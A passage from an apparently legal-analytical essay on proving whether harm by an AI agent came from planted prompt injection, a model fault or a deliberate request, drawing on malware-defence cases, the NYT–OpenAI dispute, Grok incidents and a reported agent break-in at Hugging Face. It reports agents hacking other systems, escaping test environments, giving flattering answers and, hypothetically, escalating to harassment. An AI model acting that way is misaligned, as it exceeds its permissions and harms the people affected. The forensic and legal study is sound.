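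Brenner and colleagues point out that the prosecution had to prove a negative beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants in the other cases had a little more evidence. Police had charged Julian Green over illegal images, and an expert found eleven Trojans on his computer. The prosecution offered no evidence against him, partly because it couldn't rule out that someone else had handled the machine. Eugene Pitts, an accountant in Alabama, blamed a virus for more than $630,000 of income missing from his own tax returns. The returns he filed for his clients were unaffected, but the jury acquitted him too.

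Investigators have since become better at answering such claims. They ask what the suspect program could do, when it arrived and whether it ever ran. They can also look for traces of a wiping tool, which may remain on the disk for a while because the tool can't wipe itself. *Technical Soddi Defenses* (Steel, 2014; the initials stand for "some other dude did it") reviewed ten years of American cases. When Matthew Bandy, a teenager in Arizona, blamed malware for illegal images, an examination found that the malware had arrived after the offence and had no way of secretly downloading the images. In another case, the judge excluded an expert's theory about a virus because only the defendant's speculation supported it.

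Steel found no published American acquittal in which this was the main defence. This is limited evidence, because American juries give no reasons when they acquit and prosecutors can't appeal, so most acquittals never produce a published decision. Steel also thought the defence had failed to catch on, but Richard, Case and colleagues (2020) describe it as common.

A defendant who blames malware is sometimes right. Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, was in charge of a class when pornographic adverts appeared on the classroom computer. The trial court did not let her lawyers argue that malware was responsible, and the jury convicted her. Independent experts later found advertising software on the computer, and the pages had loaded so close together that a program had probably opened them. A court vacated the conviction in 2007, and she eventually pleaded to one count of disorderly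 conduct.

### Evidence for each explanation

Investigators can test a hijacking claim by checking whether the agent read the suspect text before it acted, and whether it acts differently when they rerun the step without that text.

| Evidence | Planted text | Faulty model or instructions | Deliberate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the full log | An outsider's passage, which the agent read before it acted | Nothing from an outsider that would lead to the action | A request in the user's messages or the operator's settings |
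| When someone runs the step again | The harm becomes rarer without the passage | The harm recurs without any outside text | The harm becomes rarer without the request |
| Others affected | Agents that read the same text | Many unrelated users, often soon after an update | Usually nobody else's agent |
| Who gains | A stranger | Often nobody | The user or operator |

An agent is easier to investigate than Caffrey's computer in one respect. Caffrey told the jury that the police could not have tested every file on his computer. A model's context is finite, and an investigator can read all of it if the operator has kept the context of every session, including those in which the agent wrote its memories. If the investigator finds no hostile text, that is strong evidence against a hijacking, though a plausible false fact may escape notice.

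Someone can also stage the evidence. Brenner and colleagues mention that a person could leave a computer unprotected to blame a hacker later. A dishonest operator could go further by putting hostile text on a page it secretly controls and sending its agent there. The log would look just like a real victim's, so the investigator would have to find out who controlled the page and where any money went.

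The explanations also overlap. A model that obeys a stranger's text has been attacked, but it also has a weakness, and a model that misreads an ambiguous order may be partly following its user. Outsiders may be unable to tell which explanation is right. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent told by its operator to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates to harassment. The customer who receives the messages can't tell whether the company ordered them, a stranger hijacked the agent, or the agent came up with the method itself.

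### OpenAI and *The New York Times*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, attaching examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts and needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not name the person or accuse the newspaper of breaking any hacking law.

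Nobody had planted text for an innocent user's agent to find, so the dispute was over whether the outputs came from a deliberate request or a fault in the model. OpenAI argued for both. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that the same motion attributed the outputs to unintended repetition of training data and to the model making things up, problems that OpenAI was trying to fix.

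The New York Times replied that the opening words or sentences of an article had been enough to make the model produce the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). If so, the prompts can explain why the model recited an article, but the paragraphs the user hadn't typed must have come from its training or a web search. The newspaper's examples don't show how often ordinary users see such outputs, because they leave out failed attempts.

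An independent check of that second question took almost two years. The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers themselves thought at most 0.006% of the sample, or 1,200 conversations, might support their case, and that releasing the rest would invade users' privacy. In January 2026 a judge confirmed that OpenAI had to produce the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order sufficient protection.

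The two sides' experts then came up with similar numbers. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions. That is

24 / 20,000,000 = 0.00012%,

or 1.2 in every million conversations. The experts for the *Times* and the Daily News group found 0.00011%, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Verbatim copying is therefore rare in ordinary use, though a billion conversations at that rate would still include about 1,200 cases. The sample says little about whether the newspaper's own examples were fair, since it measures what other users received.

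The sample of 20 million conversations is also in dispute. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their articles (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. OpenAI denied breaking the order to preserve logs or misrepresenting its search tools (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By early November the court had still not decided the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

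### xAI's explanations for Grok

xAI blamed an insider in May 2025. On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process. It named nobody. A few months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed that on an employee who had not asked for approval.

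Grok's May replies fit a change to its instructions, because the subject came up for many people who hadn't asked about it, which no single user's prompt could have caused. But the replies would have looked the same if a manager had approved the change. The record of who edited the prompt and who approved the change would settle that question. xAI did not publish that record, though it did begin publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders had little reason to care which employee was responsible, since xAI was the operator either way.

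The published prompts proved useful in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. But anyone could see on GitHub that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and had then deleted the line. On 12 July xAI gave a fuller explanation, which traced the fault to instructions in an update to the software around the model. The update had been active for 16 hours, and its instructions had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

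Musk blamed users again in November 2025, after Grok had rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. He said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me", but he gave no examples. Outsiders could read many of the questions because they were public posts. Some users were clearly baiting Grok, but others had asked for a simple comparison. If a neutral question gets a flattering answer, the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions. xAI could have tested this by asking the same version of Grok the neutral questions many times in fresh sessions. An outsider could try something similar, but could not know whether xAI had changed the system since.

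### When there was no attacker

In other cases, OpenAI and xAI could point to something a person had typed, but nobody had planted instructions for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't claim otherwise. Dickinson Wright quotes its explanation, "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That account is more credible than one that shifts the blame, because a company has little reason to invent it.

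The admission led a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), to sue OpenAI on 29 September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access to other people's computers, but is not seeking damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

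The Florida Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, and at the end of September asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside group. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida also alleges that AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances of their products bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments and behaving in similar ways. If even a small part of that is true, a model acting on its own is a realistic explanation for many future incidents.

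That makes it harder for an operator whose agent really was hijacked to defend itself. The injured party can reply that agents misbehave without being attacked and that the hostile text in the log was a coincidence. The law also gives a company whose agent erred on its own a reason to claim a hijacking, because the California statute that LASST relies on bars defendants from blaming the AI but not from blaming a third party.

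In a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Indian Express, the law professor Ryan Calo says that negligence may also be hard to show when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. He sees a possibility of "victims without perpetrators". The excuse that a harm was unforeseeable weakens with each incident that becomes public, and since July 2026 a developer would struggle to use it for an agent's escape from a test.

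### Who should have to prove it?

The party that claims a hijacking usually has the best evidence about it, or could have kept it. An invented example shows how much the log matters. Suppose that out of 100 harmful incidents, 20 are hijackings, 50 are faults and 30 are deliberate, and that a complete log contains hostile text in 95% of the hijackings, 2% of the faults (by coincidence) and 10% of the deliberate cases (as a cover story).

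| State of the log | Hijackings | Faults | Deliberate | Chance of a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text present | 19 | 1 | 3 | 83% |
| Complete, no hostile text | 1 | 49 | 27 | about 1% |
| Missing | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20% |

A guilty operator benefits from losing a log that contains no hostile text. If a missing log counted in an operator's favour, or were treated as neutral, operators would have good reason to delete their records early.

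Courts have shifted the burden for similar reasons. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required them to explain their conduct. A person harmed by an agent is in much the same position as that patient. European Union law now goes partway by allowing presumptions against a manufacturer that won't disclose evidence. Brenner and colleagues think a defendant who blames malware should have to show where it is and how it could have committed the crime.

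There are good arguments against a strict rule. Everyone who might have caused the injury in *Ybarra* was in the hospital, but a hijacker is a stranger whose page may no longer exist. Part of the log may also be held by the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and a small business can't produce records it doesn't have. A strict rule would also punish careful operators who delete data to protect their customers.

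Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was careless, the court can order only what is needed to repair the harm. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) relies on this milder part of the rule and on OpenAI's alleged breach of court orders.

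Caution matters most when the result could be criminal punishment. Amero's trial went wrong partly because the jury never heard the explanation that later proved credible. A criminal defendant should have to point to some evidence of a hijacking, such as a hostile passage or a suspicious note, and the prosecution should then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This rule would occasionally let a false excuse succeed, as may have happened in Caffrey's case, but that is a usual consequence of requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

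In a civil case over who pays, it seems fairer to make the party that claims the hijacking prove it, and to require the developer to supply any evidence that only it holds. The person harmed had no say in how long anyone kept the logs. An honest operator would sometimes lose under this rule because its records had expired, but it could have reduced that risk cheaply by recording the source of each stored memory.

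The candle company could meet this burden with its log of the 3 March session, which contains the altered sentence from the supplier's website. Without the log, it would have only the note in the assistant's memory, which a dishonest employee could have typed.
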